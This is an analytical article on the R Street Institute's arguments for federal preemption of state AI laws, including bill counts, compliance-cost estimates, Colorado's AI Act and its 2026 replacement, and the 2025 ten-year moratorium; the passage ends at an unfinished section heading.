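# The R Street Institute on State AI Laws and Federal Preemption

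## R Street and the claim that state AI laws form a patchwork

The R Street Institute is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that has argued since 2024 that Congress should stop the states from writing their own rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Former employees of the free-market Heartland Institute founded it in 2012. According to *About R Street*, the institute's mission is to support "free markets and limited, effective government", and it accepts no government funding. Tax filings in ProPublica's *R Street Institute* show revenue of $15.1 million in 2024, 99.2% of it from contributions. Known donors include the Hewlett Foundation, whose *R Street Institute* (2024) lists a $1.25 million grant for general support, and Google, which names R Street in its 2025 list of groups that receive the most substantial contributions from its US policy team. Google's list gives no amounts and also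 includes the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brookings Institution. R Street's main author on AI is Adam Thierer, a senior fellow who previously spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, according to the biographical note in his *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In its 2025 impact report, R Street credits its scholars with "originating the idea of an AI moratorium" and with testifying to Congress about it four times that year.

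Thierer wants federal preemption as the remedy. A valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole field. Lawyers call preemption express when the statute states it outright. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, for example, forbids any state or local rule that in effect stops a company from offering telecommunications service. A moratorium is a time-limited ban on making or enforcing a kind of law. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 imposed one on new state taxes on internet access, and Congress made it permanent in 2016. In a May 2024 paper, the R Street Institute cited both statutes as models for AI and proposed a "learning period" moratorium, a pause on new AI regulation while lawmakers study which problems need rules. The Senate rejected a ten-year version in 2025.

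Thierer mostly objects to ex ante rules, which impose duties before any harm has happened, such as compulsory audits or licences. Ex post rules penalise harm afterwards. Many of them are generally applicable laws, which cover conduct regardless of the technology used. A ban on hiring discrimination, for example, applies whether an employer rejects applicants with software or by hand. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that states should keep policing harmful uses of AI through generally applicable laws, while Congress should preempt state rules that require AI audits and impact assessments.

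R Street uses "patchwork" to mean many differing state and local AI rules that a company selling nationwide must meet at once. The claim holds only if the rules are numerous and differ in ways that add to companies' costs.

### What the bill counts measure

R Street's numerical evidence for a patchwork is a running count of bills. In May 2024 the institute warned of over 700 federal and state proposals, of which more than 100 were in Congress and roughly 600 in the states. A year later *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer 2025), which Thierer wrote with the law scholar Kevin Frazier for the legal site Lawfare, counted a thousand bills in just over four months, or "almost eight" a day. By early 2026 Frazier and Thierer put the 2025 total at over 1,200 bills proposed and more than 180 passed, in an article that R Street carries on its website with a disclaimer that the opinions are their own.

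The highest count for 2026 comes from MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for clients. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026) listed 1,561 bills from 45 states by March, with sessions still running. That same month, the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) reported just over 800, based on the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracker. The first count is about twice the second because MultiState and NCSL define AI bills differently, so comparing one tracker's figure for one year with the other's for the next can be misleading.

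Most bills also fail. By Frazier and Thierer's own figures, about 15% of the 2025 proposals passed, though other counts for that year differ. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts fewer laws. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), a fact-check for the Consumer Federation of America, counts more because it uses a Vanderbilt University database that includes nearly everything. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports a tally by a technology policy center at New York University (NYU). Winters and Weiland also report a much narrower count by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), whose tracker covers only bills that regulate private organisations and apply across sectors.

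| Count for 2025 | Bills | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frazier and Thierer, on the R Street Institute's site | over 1,200 | over 180 | about 15% |
| Winters and Weiland, from Vanderbilt's database, to August | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| NYU's center, in Tech Policy Press | no figure | 159 | no figure |
| IAPP's tracker, in Winters and Weiland, to July | 56 | 6 | 11% |

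The gap between a thousand bills and 56 is mostly due to what the bills contain. Frazier and Thierer's thousand includes some federal bills and bills to promote AI in government. It also includes bills to study how agencies use AI, which they call the wisest of all. The total that R Street presents as a threat even includes Montana's "right to compute" law, which protects public access to computing power and which both authors applaud. Fewer bills are aimed at business. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) reports that the NCSL tracked 589 private-sector AI bills in 2025, about half of the 1,200. That is still a steep rise from an estimated 86 in 2023.

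Frazier and Thierer say that "most state AI bills look to preemptively regulate in some fashion". They may be right, but they give no figure and no way to check the claim. Winters and Weiland cite a lower estimate from Dean Ball, a Trump White House technology official, who put the number of bills that amount to real regulation at a few dozen. His estimate is awkward for R Street because Frazier and Thierer rely on his earlier case for preemption.

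When Thierer testified in September 2025, he described more than 1,000 bills as "already pending", citing the May article. By Winters and Weiland's count, 219 had become law by then and most of the others had stalled or failed, though some could carry over because most states run two-year sessions. The number of bills also does not predict the number of laws very well. By March 2026, MultiState had counted more bills for the year than in all of 2025, but NYU's center found 109 new AI laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025.

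### What compliance would cost

A few dozen real laws could still be expensive if they clash, and this is R Street's stronger argument. Frazier and Thierer point to terms such as "consequential decisions", "substantial factors" and "high-risk" that recur in state bills without a settled meaning. Bills even define "artificial intelligence" differently, so a company would have to work out state by state whether the law covers its product. Frazier and Thierer also worry about repeated audits. New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the most capable AI models, would in its 2025 form have required a yearly inspection by an outside party. If several states copied it, a laboratory might need different auditors applying different measures to the same model.

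Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they are hardest on firms with little revenue. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer (2025) asked members of Congress to picture an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions". Frazier and Thierer make the same point about open-source developers, who give their software away and seldom have a legal department. Supporters of state regulation concede some of this. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI law in 2024 while warning that such laws would create "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI", meaning firms that build AI systems and firms that use them on customers or staff.

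In his September testimony, Thierer warns that state rules could prove more costly and confusing than the European Union's, citing two articles by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank. Rinehart does not make that comparison in either article.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) started with official estimates for two California privacy rules, one on risk assessments and one on automated decisions, and for a proposed federal reporting rule. He then asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours each rule would require. California had assumed that the risk-assessment rule would take each business 120 hours in the first year. Estimates from Claude and Grok ranged from 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT's from 90 to 250. For the federal rule, the official figure was 333 hours per company, and the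 chatbots' estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140. Rinehart concluded that officials probably underestimate the burden, especially after the first year, though he called all the estimates "heroic". The chatbots' estimates are weak evidence that the official figures are too low, because nobody checked those estimates against a firm's actual timesheets.

In the second article, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) used four chatbots to apply the method to AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions. Most estimates fell between $2 million and $6 million per firm over ten years, and the highest was 13.4 times the lowest. Totals for the whole economy ranged from billions to low trillions of dollars even if only 5% of firms had to comply, but Rinehart wrote that these were sure to be higher than the real impact.

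The ten-year figures have another problem, which Rinehart does not mention. In the March article, he uses California's own numbers to put the cost of the risk-assessment rule at $4 billion to $7 billion over a decade. But California estimated $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which adds up to less than $0.8 billion before any discounting. Treating the ten-year sum as an annual cost for ten years gives almost exactly his range, so he seems to have counted the decade twice. The September totals also look too high. The highest first-year cost for a developer was $132,000. Even if each of the next nine years cost double that, the total would be about $2.5 million, but the article gives $8.3 million. If the error is the same, the estimate of $2 million to $6 million per firm falls to roughly $220,000 to $650,000, which is still a substantial cost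 for a start-up.

The small-firm argument also depends on the law in question. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used chatbots to estimate that the RAISE Act would require 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year after that. He equates the first-year burden with one full-time employee. But the bill targeted models that cost at least $100 million to train (and others built on them), and one more employee adds little to the expenses of a company with that kind of budget. A broad rule on automated decisions, which could reach a restaurant's scheduling software, is a much better example of what Thierer fears for small firms.

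None of these estimates measures the cost of a patchwork. Each gives the cost of complying with one rule. A patchwork adds the cost of complying with a second state's rule for a firm that already complies with the first, and that could be nearly nothing or nearly as much as the first. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, also leaves this out when he scales up a projection for Colorado's law to a national loss of up to 713,000 jobs by 2030. A single federal law with Colorado's terms would produce the same number, so the figure reflects the law's strictness rather than differences between states. The App Association, a trade group for small developers, seems about right in telling S&P Global that a patchwork threatens heavy costs but that the full economic impact "remains uncertain".

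### Difference and conflict

Critics deny that state AI laws form much of a patchwork. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wrote in 2025 that the industry's complaint "is not grounded in fact". Their examples are narrow laws. Two-thirds of states had acted against AI-generated deepfake pornography and half against deceptive AI election material, while Tennessee and California protected artists from unauthorised use of their likeness. Most of these laws target conduct that no legitimate company needs to engage in. Winters and Weiland rely on the six broad laws in the IAPP's tracker, and they add that a thousand AI bills are only 0.4% of the nearly 250,000 bills that state legislators introduce in a year. The second point is weak, because one badly drafted law in a large state can matter more than hundreds of bills that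 fail.

The six laws are a stronger reply, but a tracker of broad laws misses what states have done since. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead*, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press that legislators had stepped back from sweeping bills and returned with more targeted ones. This fits the critics' description of state law as targeted, but it also multiplies the separate rules on a single product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and calls the result an "increasingly fragmented compliance landscape". *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, a lobby group for start-ups, attributes the problem to inconsistency across the rules rather than to any single rule. So there is fair evidence, some of it from outside R Street, that state rules differ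 or soon will.

Differences between state laws are a nuisance for companies, but conflicts are worse and harder to prove. If one state requires a safety report every year and another requires one every quarter, a company can file quarterly and satisfy both. If one state required lenders to record applicants' race to test software for bias, and another forbade them to record it, no single product could comply with both laws. Thierer's testimony mostly describes differences rather than conflicts. He said firms will have to follow "the most aggressive regulatory baseline", which works only if complying with the strictest state's law also satisfies every other state's. He objects that California or New York ends up deciding for the whole country, which would also be true if the other 48 states passed no AI laws.

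Frazier and Thierer go further in their 2026 article, claiming that even the richest laboratories cannot afford to train a model to two standards, let alone 50. They cite Thierer's testimony, which contains no figures on training costs. The claim would matter if two states demanded incompatible behaviour from the model itself. But the article's leading examples, the frontier-model laws of California and New York, require disclosures, risk assessments and transparency, and Frazier and Thierer call the two laws similar. A company can write a separate report for each state about the same model. Even rules on what a chatbot may say need not require a second training run. Rinehart notes in the RAISE Act piece that leading developers now put content filters and monitoring on top of the model. Those filters could in principle vary by state.

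To show a real conflict, R Street would need to name two provisions, in force in different states, that a company cannot comply with at the same time. Short of that, it could document a firm that pulled a product from one state, or kept a separate version for it, because the laws clashed, or an audit that one regulator accepted and another rejected. Compliance records from a firm operating in both states, with the added cost of the second state's law listed separately, would be better evidence of the expense than a chatbot's guess. Frazier and Thierer's example of a laboratory looking for different auditors in different states comes closest to showing a conflict, but in May 2025 they were describing laws that no state had yet passed.

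## The Colorado AI Act and the kinds of state law R Street opposes

In their May 2025 article, Frazier and Thierer object most to state measures that regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and to those that target algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful unequal treatment or effect caused by the use of an automated system. By then, dozens of states had considered bills against it, and Colorado had enacted one. A working group of legislators from more than 45 states coordinated the leading bills, hoping for a uniform law.

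That working group is a problem for the patchwork argument, because its success would have given companies roughly the same duties everywhere. Frazier and Thierer would presumably still have objected, since their main objection is to ex ante rules. They do praise some state measures, including Montana's "right to compute" law, bills to study how agencies use AI, and Utah's "regulatory mitigation", under which companies and a state office develop safeguards together for particular uses of AI.

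The R Street Institute's *Colorado’s AI law sparks regret*, written shortly before a special session of the state's legislature in August 2025, argues that Colorado made policy in the wrong order and that lawmakers should regulate only after letting companies release products and studying any resulting harm. The article would let states regulate how their residents use AI in specific contexts, but not dictate AI development for the whole country.

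### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually known as the Colorado AI Act, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which were those that made "consequential decisions" or were a "substantial factor" in them. A consequential decision was one that materially affected whether a Colorado resident could get education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or at what price or on what terms. A substantial factor was any AI output that assisted in such a decision and could change its outcome. Calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers were exempt unless they made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them.

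Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer also had to give its customers documents on the system's intended uses, training data, limitations and testing for bias. If the developer learned that a system in use had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer.

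Deployers had more duties. They needed a risk management programme and an impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's purpose, data, performance and risk of discrimination. They had to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system, and to tell people in advance that AI would play a part in a decision. Anyone who got an unfavourable decision was entitled to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

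Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Small developers had no such exemption, so Thierer's entrepreneur in a dorm room would have had to write the documents. The legislature did limit duplication between states by accepting an impact assessment prepared for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect.

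Much of the Colorado AI Act looks permissible under R Street's own test. Most of the duties fell on companies that used AI to make decisions about Colorado residents, and developers' duties largely concerned documents rather than how to build a model.

### A résumé-screening tool under three sets of rules

Suppose a Denver furniture company with 200 employees buys a tool that scores job applications from 1 to 100. A recruiter interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The tool marks applicants down for gaps in employment, so women who stopped work to raise children tend to score badly. One of them gets a rejection email.

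Under the 2024 act, the tool would have been high-risk, because its score helps decide who gets a job and can change the result. The vendor would have had to explain how it tested the tool for bias. The company would have had to assess the tool every year, tell applicants about it, and give the rejected woman the main reasons for the decision, including how much the score contributed. But she could not have sued under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it.

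Ordinary anti-discrimination law does let her sue. Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids an employer to reject her because she is a woman. It also forbids a neutral-looking practice that screens out women disproportionately, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Colorado also has its own Anti-Discrimination Act. But she first has to suspect the tool. Title VII does not require the company to tell her that software scored her application, and she can't tell from a single rejection email how other women fared.

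The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the Colorado AI Act and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as a score that determines who gets a job interview. A company using such a score must post a notice where applicants will see it. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, and explain how to find out the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. The applicant can correct a wrong employment date but not the score itself, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable".

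The law no longer requires an impact assessment, a risk management programme or reasonable care. If the woman sues for discrimination under state law, the court must divide fault between the vendor and the company. The vendor is liable only if the company used the tool as the vendor intended or marketed it. A contract cannot make either of them pay for the other's discrimination.

She would therefore learn that software had scored her, but perhaps not why it scored her badly. The headline of KUNC's *Colorado’s AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology* (2026) refers to that loss. The attorney general's rules could restore part of the explanation. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the August draft set detailed standards for what a company must disclose after a rejection.

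### R Street's four objections

Colorado defined three of the terms that Frazier and Thierer call vague: "high-risk", "consequential decision" and "substantial factor". "Substantial factor" was too broad, because almost any score that a recruiter looks at could change a decision. The act did not define "reasonable care", and Frazier and Thierer argue that trial courts should not have to work out what it means in building a model. But courts have long applied that standard to drivers and doctors, and the act listed steps that a company could take to meet it.

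Still, even Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have enforced the act, called it "problematic" and said "it needs to be fixed", as the R Street Institute points out. The new wording has not settled the matter. In October 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the state to narrow its draft rule on when a tool "materially influences" a decision.

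R Street's second complaint, that the act treated companies as guilty until proven innocent, is wrong about the burden of proof. If a company carried out its listed duties, the court had to presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A company did have to prove that it qualified for an exemption, or that it had found and fixed a violation itself. But R Street is right that the act could penalise a company that had harmed nobody. The furniture company would have broken the law by skipping its yearly assessment even if the tool treated every applicant fairly. Defenders of early duties can answer that a faulty screening tool may reject thousands of people before anyone sues. The strength of that argument depends on whether the assessments would have caught the fault, and there is no evidence either way because the act never took effect.

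The R Street Institute also argues that existing civil rights and consumer protection laws already cover many of the risks. The act's text largely supports this, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only treatment or effects that were already unlawful. The act added a duty to look for discrimination, keep records and tell people about the system. Its defenders say this duty was the point, because applicants rarely learn why an automated system rejected them, so a right to sue is of little use to them. This is a good answer, and R Street's article does not address it. However, it is a better argument for notices and explanations than for a yearly assessment that the rejected applicant might never see.

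R Street's article makes a last, technical objection that bias is inherent in systems trained on huge datasets to produce the next most probable word, and that attempts to remove it can tilt the results in another direction. That may be true of large language models, but a résumé scorer need not be one. The act also required reasonable care against foreseeable risks, not a tool free of bias. The furniture company could have shown such care by comparing the scores of men and women, telling the vendor to ignore career gaps, or dropping the tool. As evidence for this objection, the article quotes European Parliament officials on "shared uncertainty" over the European Union's AI Act, but the officials were discussing how to interpret a provision on the use of sensitive personal data. That legal question has little to do with whether engineers can reduce bias.

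### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

The act passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May 2024. His letter asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the start date, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He also called for a "cohesive federal approach" that would preempt varied state burdens, which is why R Street's authors quote him so often. Frazier and Thierer present his phrase "a complex compliance regime" as a warning about a patchwork of state laws, whereas the institute's Colorado article treats it as a complaint about Colorado's act alone.

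Fixing the act took two years. A state task force reported in January 2025 but offered no concrete solution, and attempts to amend the act failed that spring. In a special session that August, legislators settled for moving the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. According to LexBlog, the order named Colorado's act as one that would force AI systems to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. Two weeks later, the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side with its own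 equal protection claim.

No court has ruled on whether the act was constitutional. The parties jointly asked for a pause, which the magistrate judge granted on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that companies could not be penalized or investigated for anything they did up to 14 days after a ruling on an injunction. The judge's order gave xAI 28 days to renew its challenge after Colorado adopted new rules or a new law, according to HR Dive (2026).

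Legislators introduced the new law, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it within two weeks, and Polis signed it straight away. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the new law and the 2024 act it replaced. He accepted a provision giving companies 60 days to correct violations without penalty, but insisted that it expire, which it does in 2030. The attorney general need not offer this period to companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

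As of early December 2026, the new duties have not begun. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the rules that will fill in the details. Weiser's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The promise will not bind Jena Griswold, who won the November election for attorney general. She will also have few people for the job, because the legislature gave the department only $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that it needs the equivalent of 0.4 extra employees.

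R Street can fairly claim that it was right about the 2024 act. The governor, the attorney general and eventually the sponsor all agreed that the act needed changing, and companies spent two years preparing for duties that never applied. The new law also leaves discrimination to existing law, as Thierer recommends. R Street does not seem to have commented on the new law.

The episode is much weaker support for federal preemption. Colorado corrected its own mistake before any company had to comply, and Congress had no part in it. Federal pressure probably helped. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. But Polis had asked for changes in 2024, long before the executive order. The working group behind the new bill had met for six months by early May, according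 to testimony in Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026), so it probably started before the order too.

Colorado also still regulates automated decisions, and its rules differ from California's, which start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. If the furniture company's recruiter properly reviewed every application and had the authority to overrule the tool, Colorado's rules would apply but California's would not. This difference is an example of the patchwork R Street describes, but it is not a conflict, because a company hiring in both states could give every applicant California's longer notice beforehand and Colorado's explanation after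 a rejection.

### The frontier-model laws

R Street's case against state rules on frontier models rests more on their effects outside the state. A developer usually builds one model for the whole country, so one state's rules on how it is built affect everyone else. Frazier and Thierer made this argument about California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the bill would have required safety assessments, independent audits and a kill switch for the largest models. Frazier and Thierer called it "constitutionally problematic" because many of the leading models come from California.

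The laws that followed require less. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, so a developer that meets New York's deadline also meets California's. R Street has conceded that both laws, as enacted, are more moderate than the earlier versions, though it would still prefer such rules to be made at the federal level.

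Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This is close to the situation Frazier and Thierer feared, in which laboratories hire different auditors for different states. Only Illinois requires such an audit so far, but California may follow. Mills reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to recommend new safety measures, and that these will probably include outside evaluators. If California then refused to accept an audit done for Illinois, R Street would have an actual case of states requiring separate audits, which it has lacked so far.

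## The ten-year moratorium of 2025

Thierer's plan for a "learning period", which the R Street Institute published in May 2024, was milder than the ban the Senate voted down thirteen months later. It would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator, new licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability", and it would have restricted the federal government as well as the states. Thierer did not say how long the pause should last, but he wanted it to give small firms and open-source developers time to grow. He accepted that the states should keep some of their traditional powers, including those over education, insurance and law enforcement.

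He offered two moratoriums as models: the Internet Tax Freedom Act's ban on state internet taxes, and the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which kept federal regulators from burdening the new business of flying people into space. Neither is a close match. The tax act covers only taxes, and the spaceflight act restrains federal agencies, so it is no precedent for stopping the states. Both were temporary measures that have lasted a long time. The tax ban is now permanent, and the spaceflight moratorium runs until 2028.

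Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, proposed the moratorium to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee that April. He now preferred outright preemption of state rules that impede "algorithmic commerce and speech", but he doubted that Congress could agree on the contents of a federal framework, so he offered the moratorium as an alternative. He argued that it should at least cover state rules on frontier models, and that Congress should consider extending it to discrimination laws like Colorado's. The filing still proposed limits on new federal rules, but it did not repeat the exceptions for education, insurance and law enforcement.

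### What the House clause covered

Six weeks later the same committee approved a moratorium. A clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1*, the tax and spending package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. It put no limit on federal rules and left out Thierer's three exceptions. It also applied to existing laws, whereas his plan dealt with new ones.

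The clause applied to three kinds of technology. An AI model was a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation to replace or materially influence a human decision. The last definition does not require AI, so a credit score from an old-fashioned statistical formula would fit it.

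A state could still enforce a law that met three conditions. The law's primary purpose and effect had to be helping people deploy AI, for example by removing legal obstacles or speeding up permits. It could not impose requirements on design, data handling, documentation, liability and the like, unless federal law imposed them or a generally applicable law imposed them equally on comparable systems without AI. Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for AI systems as for comparable systems without AI. States could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

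In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a set of questions and answers on R Street's website, Frazier and Thierer (2025) explain the exceptions with two cases. They conclude that a general privacy law such as California's, which applies to businesses based on their revenue or the amount of data they handle, would stay in force. But if a state amended its privacy law to require impact assessments only from companies using AI models, they write, the moratorium could block that amendment while leaving the rest of the law in force.

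The second answer is right, but the first is less secure than Frazier and Thierer suggest. They treat the three conditions as alternatives, so that a law needs to meet only one, but the House joined them with "and". A privacy law is meant to protect people's data rather than to help anyone deploy AI, so on a literal reading it fails the first condition. It would then survive only if a court decided that a general law does not "regulate" AI. Courts might well decide that, since they often presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers unless it said so clearly. Frazier and Thierer mention this presumption but note that lawyers dispute whether it applies to express preemption.

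Real privacy laws also tend to fall between the two cases. Texas gives residents a right to opt out of "solely automated" profiling that feeds into important decisions about them. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reviewed state laws individually and rated the Texas act as possibly void. The right is part of a general privacy law, but it applies only to automated systems.

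Frazier and Thierer's advice to the states has a similar problem. They suggest that instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its anti-discrimination rules "for all automated decision-making systems used in lending". But automated decision systems are one of the three things the clause would have stopped states from regulating. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, a short statement from May 2025, Thierer praised the moratorium for limiting "backdoor AI regulation" in the form of new rules on such systems, so a state that followed the advice could have written the kind of law he wanted to stop.

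### Protection, existing law and state experiments

According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the House made two late changes. It added the exemption for criminal penalties and limited the clause to systems "entered into interstate commerce". The second change mattered for laws on governments' own use of AI. Haykel thought California's rules for its agencies and New Hampshire's ban on agencies using AI to manipulate or surveil the public would probably survive because they do not regulate interstate commerce.

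On 21 May Thierer testified for the moratorium before a House subcommittee. He said American developers were caught between a "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state mandates. He quoted three Democratic governors who had worried about excessive state rules, but cited only one, Colorado's Jared Polis, as endorsing a federal moratorium. The House passed the bill the next morning by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

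By then 40 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against the clause. *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (Gorecki, Chun and Singer, 2025) quotes their warning that the clause would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms". They worried most about losing privacy opt-outs and risk assessments, and they complained that Congress was removing state protections without having passed any of its own.

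Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress has overridden state rules without substituting a new regime before, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act. The tax example holds, but the telecommunications one is weak because the Federal Communications Commission kept regulating that industry, and AI has no federal regulator of that kind. Thierer himself complained in a 2024 article that the commission still regulates too much.

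In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025), of the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, offers R Street a better precedent for the moratorium but explains why it is too narrow. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and also cut federal rules on the same subjects, so Congress replaced regulation with competition. But it left alone state laws on liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and much else. Bullock writes that a ban on every state law regulating aeroplanes would have been out of the question. The broad preemption of state rules on medical devices, which Frazier and Thierer also cite, comes with an elaborate federal system for approving the devices. Bullock found no earlier measure that preempted state law as broadly as the moratorium with as few federal rules in its place. He agrees with R Street that early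 state rules can lock a new technology into a bad path, which is a reason to preempt early.

R Street's main answer is that existing law already protects people. Thierer's testimony lists unfair and deceptive practices law, civil rights law, product recalls, product defects law and the common law (rules that courts have built up through their decisions). He quotes the Massachusetts attorney general, who said in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Frazier and Thierer also quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that "there is no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

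This is a good answer where the harm was already illegal. Illinois passed a law in 2024 that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, including by using postcodes as a stand-in for race. Haykel thought the moratorium would probably have voided it. Lichfield, a former editor of *WIRED*, replies in effect in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium* (2025) that Illinois would have lost little, because racial discrimination in hiring is illegal with or without software.

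But the Illinois law also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in these decisions, which a ban on discrimination does not. Neil Chilson of the libertarian Abundance Institute, whom Lichfield quotes, says a state can handle such cases by requiring the same disclosure for all similar systems, whether or not they use AI. That would have been awkward under the House clause, because its definitions covered nearly every form of computer scoring and left only things like paper checklists for comparison. Illinois would probably have had to require a notice from employers who scored applicants by hand.

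Thierer's evidence also consists mostly of officials saying that they have the power to act. Such statements show that old laws can apply to AI, but not how often anyone wins a case with them. One of the largest recoveries in a related field came from a law written for a particular technology. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025) reports that Facebook paid $650 million to settle claims over facial-recognition tagging under a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data. Forty attorneys general, whose job is to enforce the general laws that R Street relies on, did not think those laws were enough. They have an interest in keeping their own powers, but they also know better than most people what they can win under existing laws.

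Critics also objected that the moratorium would end state experiments. Frazier and Thierer answer that states could still experiment with technology-neutral laws, and that separate audit and reporting rules for AI developers in even two states would impose a real cost on smaller laboratories. Lichfield accepts part of this. He supports a narrow moratorium on rules about how companies build AI, and he compares the other state laws to speed limits, which regulate how people drive but not what Ford makes. He is too generous in saying that Thierer's original plan addressed only rules on developers, since Thierer targeted Colorado's law from the start. But the distinction is useful, because a rule on building a model affects customers in every state, which makes it a poor local experiment, much worse than a rule on how landlords or employers in one state use a model.

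Lichfield also points out that lawmakers who want a learning period would learn more from 50 states trying different rules than from a pause. During a pause, they could see which harms appear without special rules for AI, but not whether requiring audits or notices prevents those harms, because no state would be enforcing such requirements.

### Broadband money and the Blackburn–Cruz compromise

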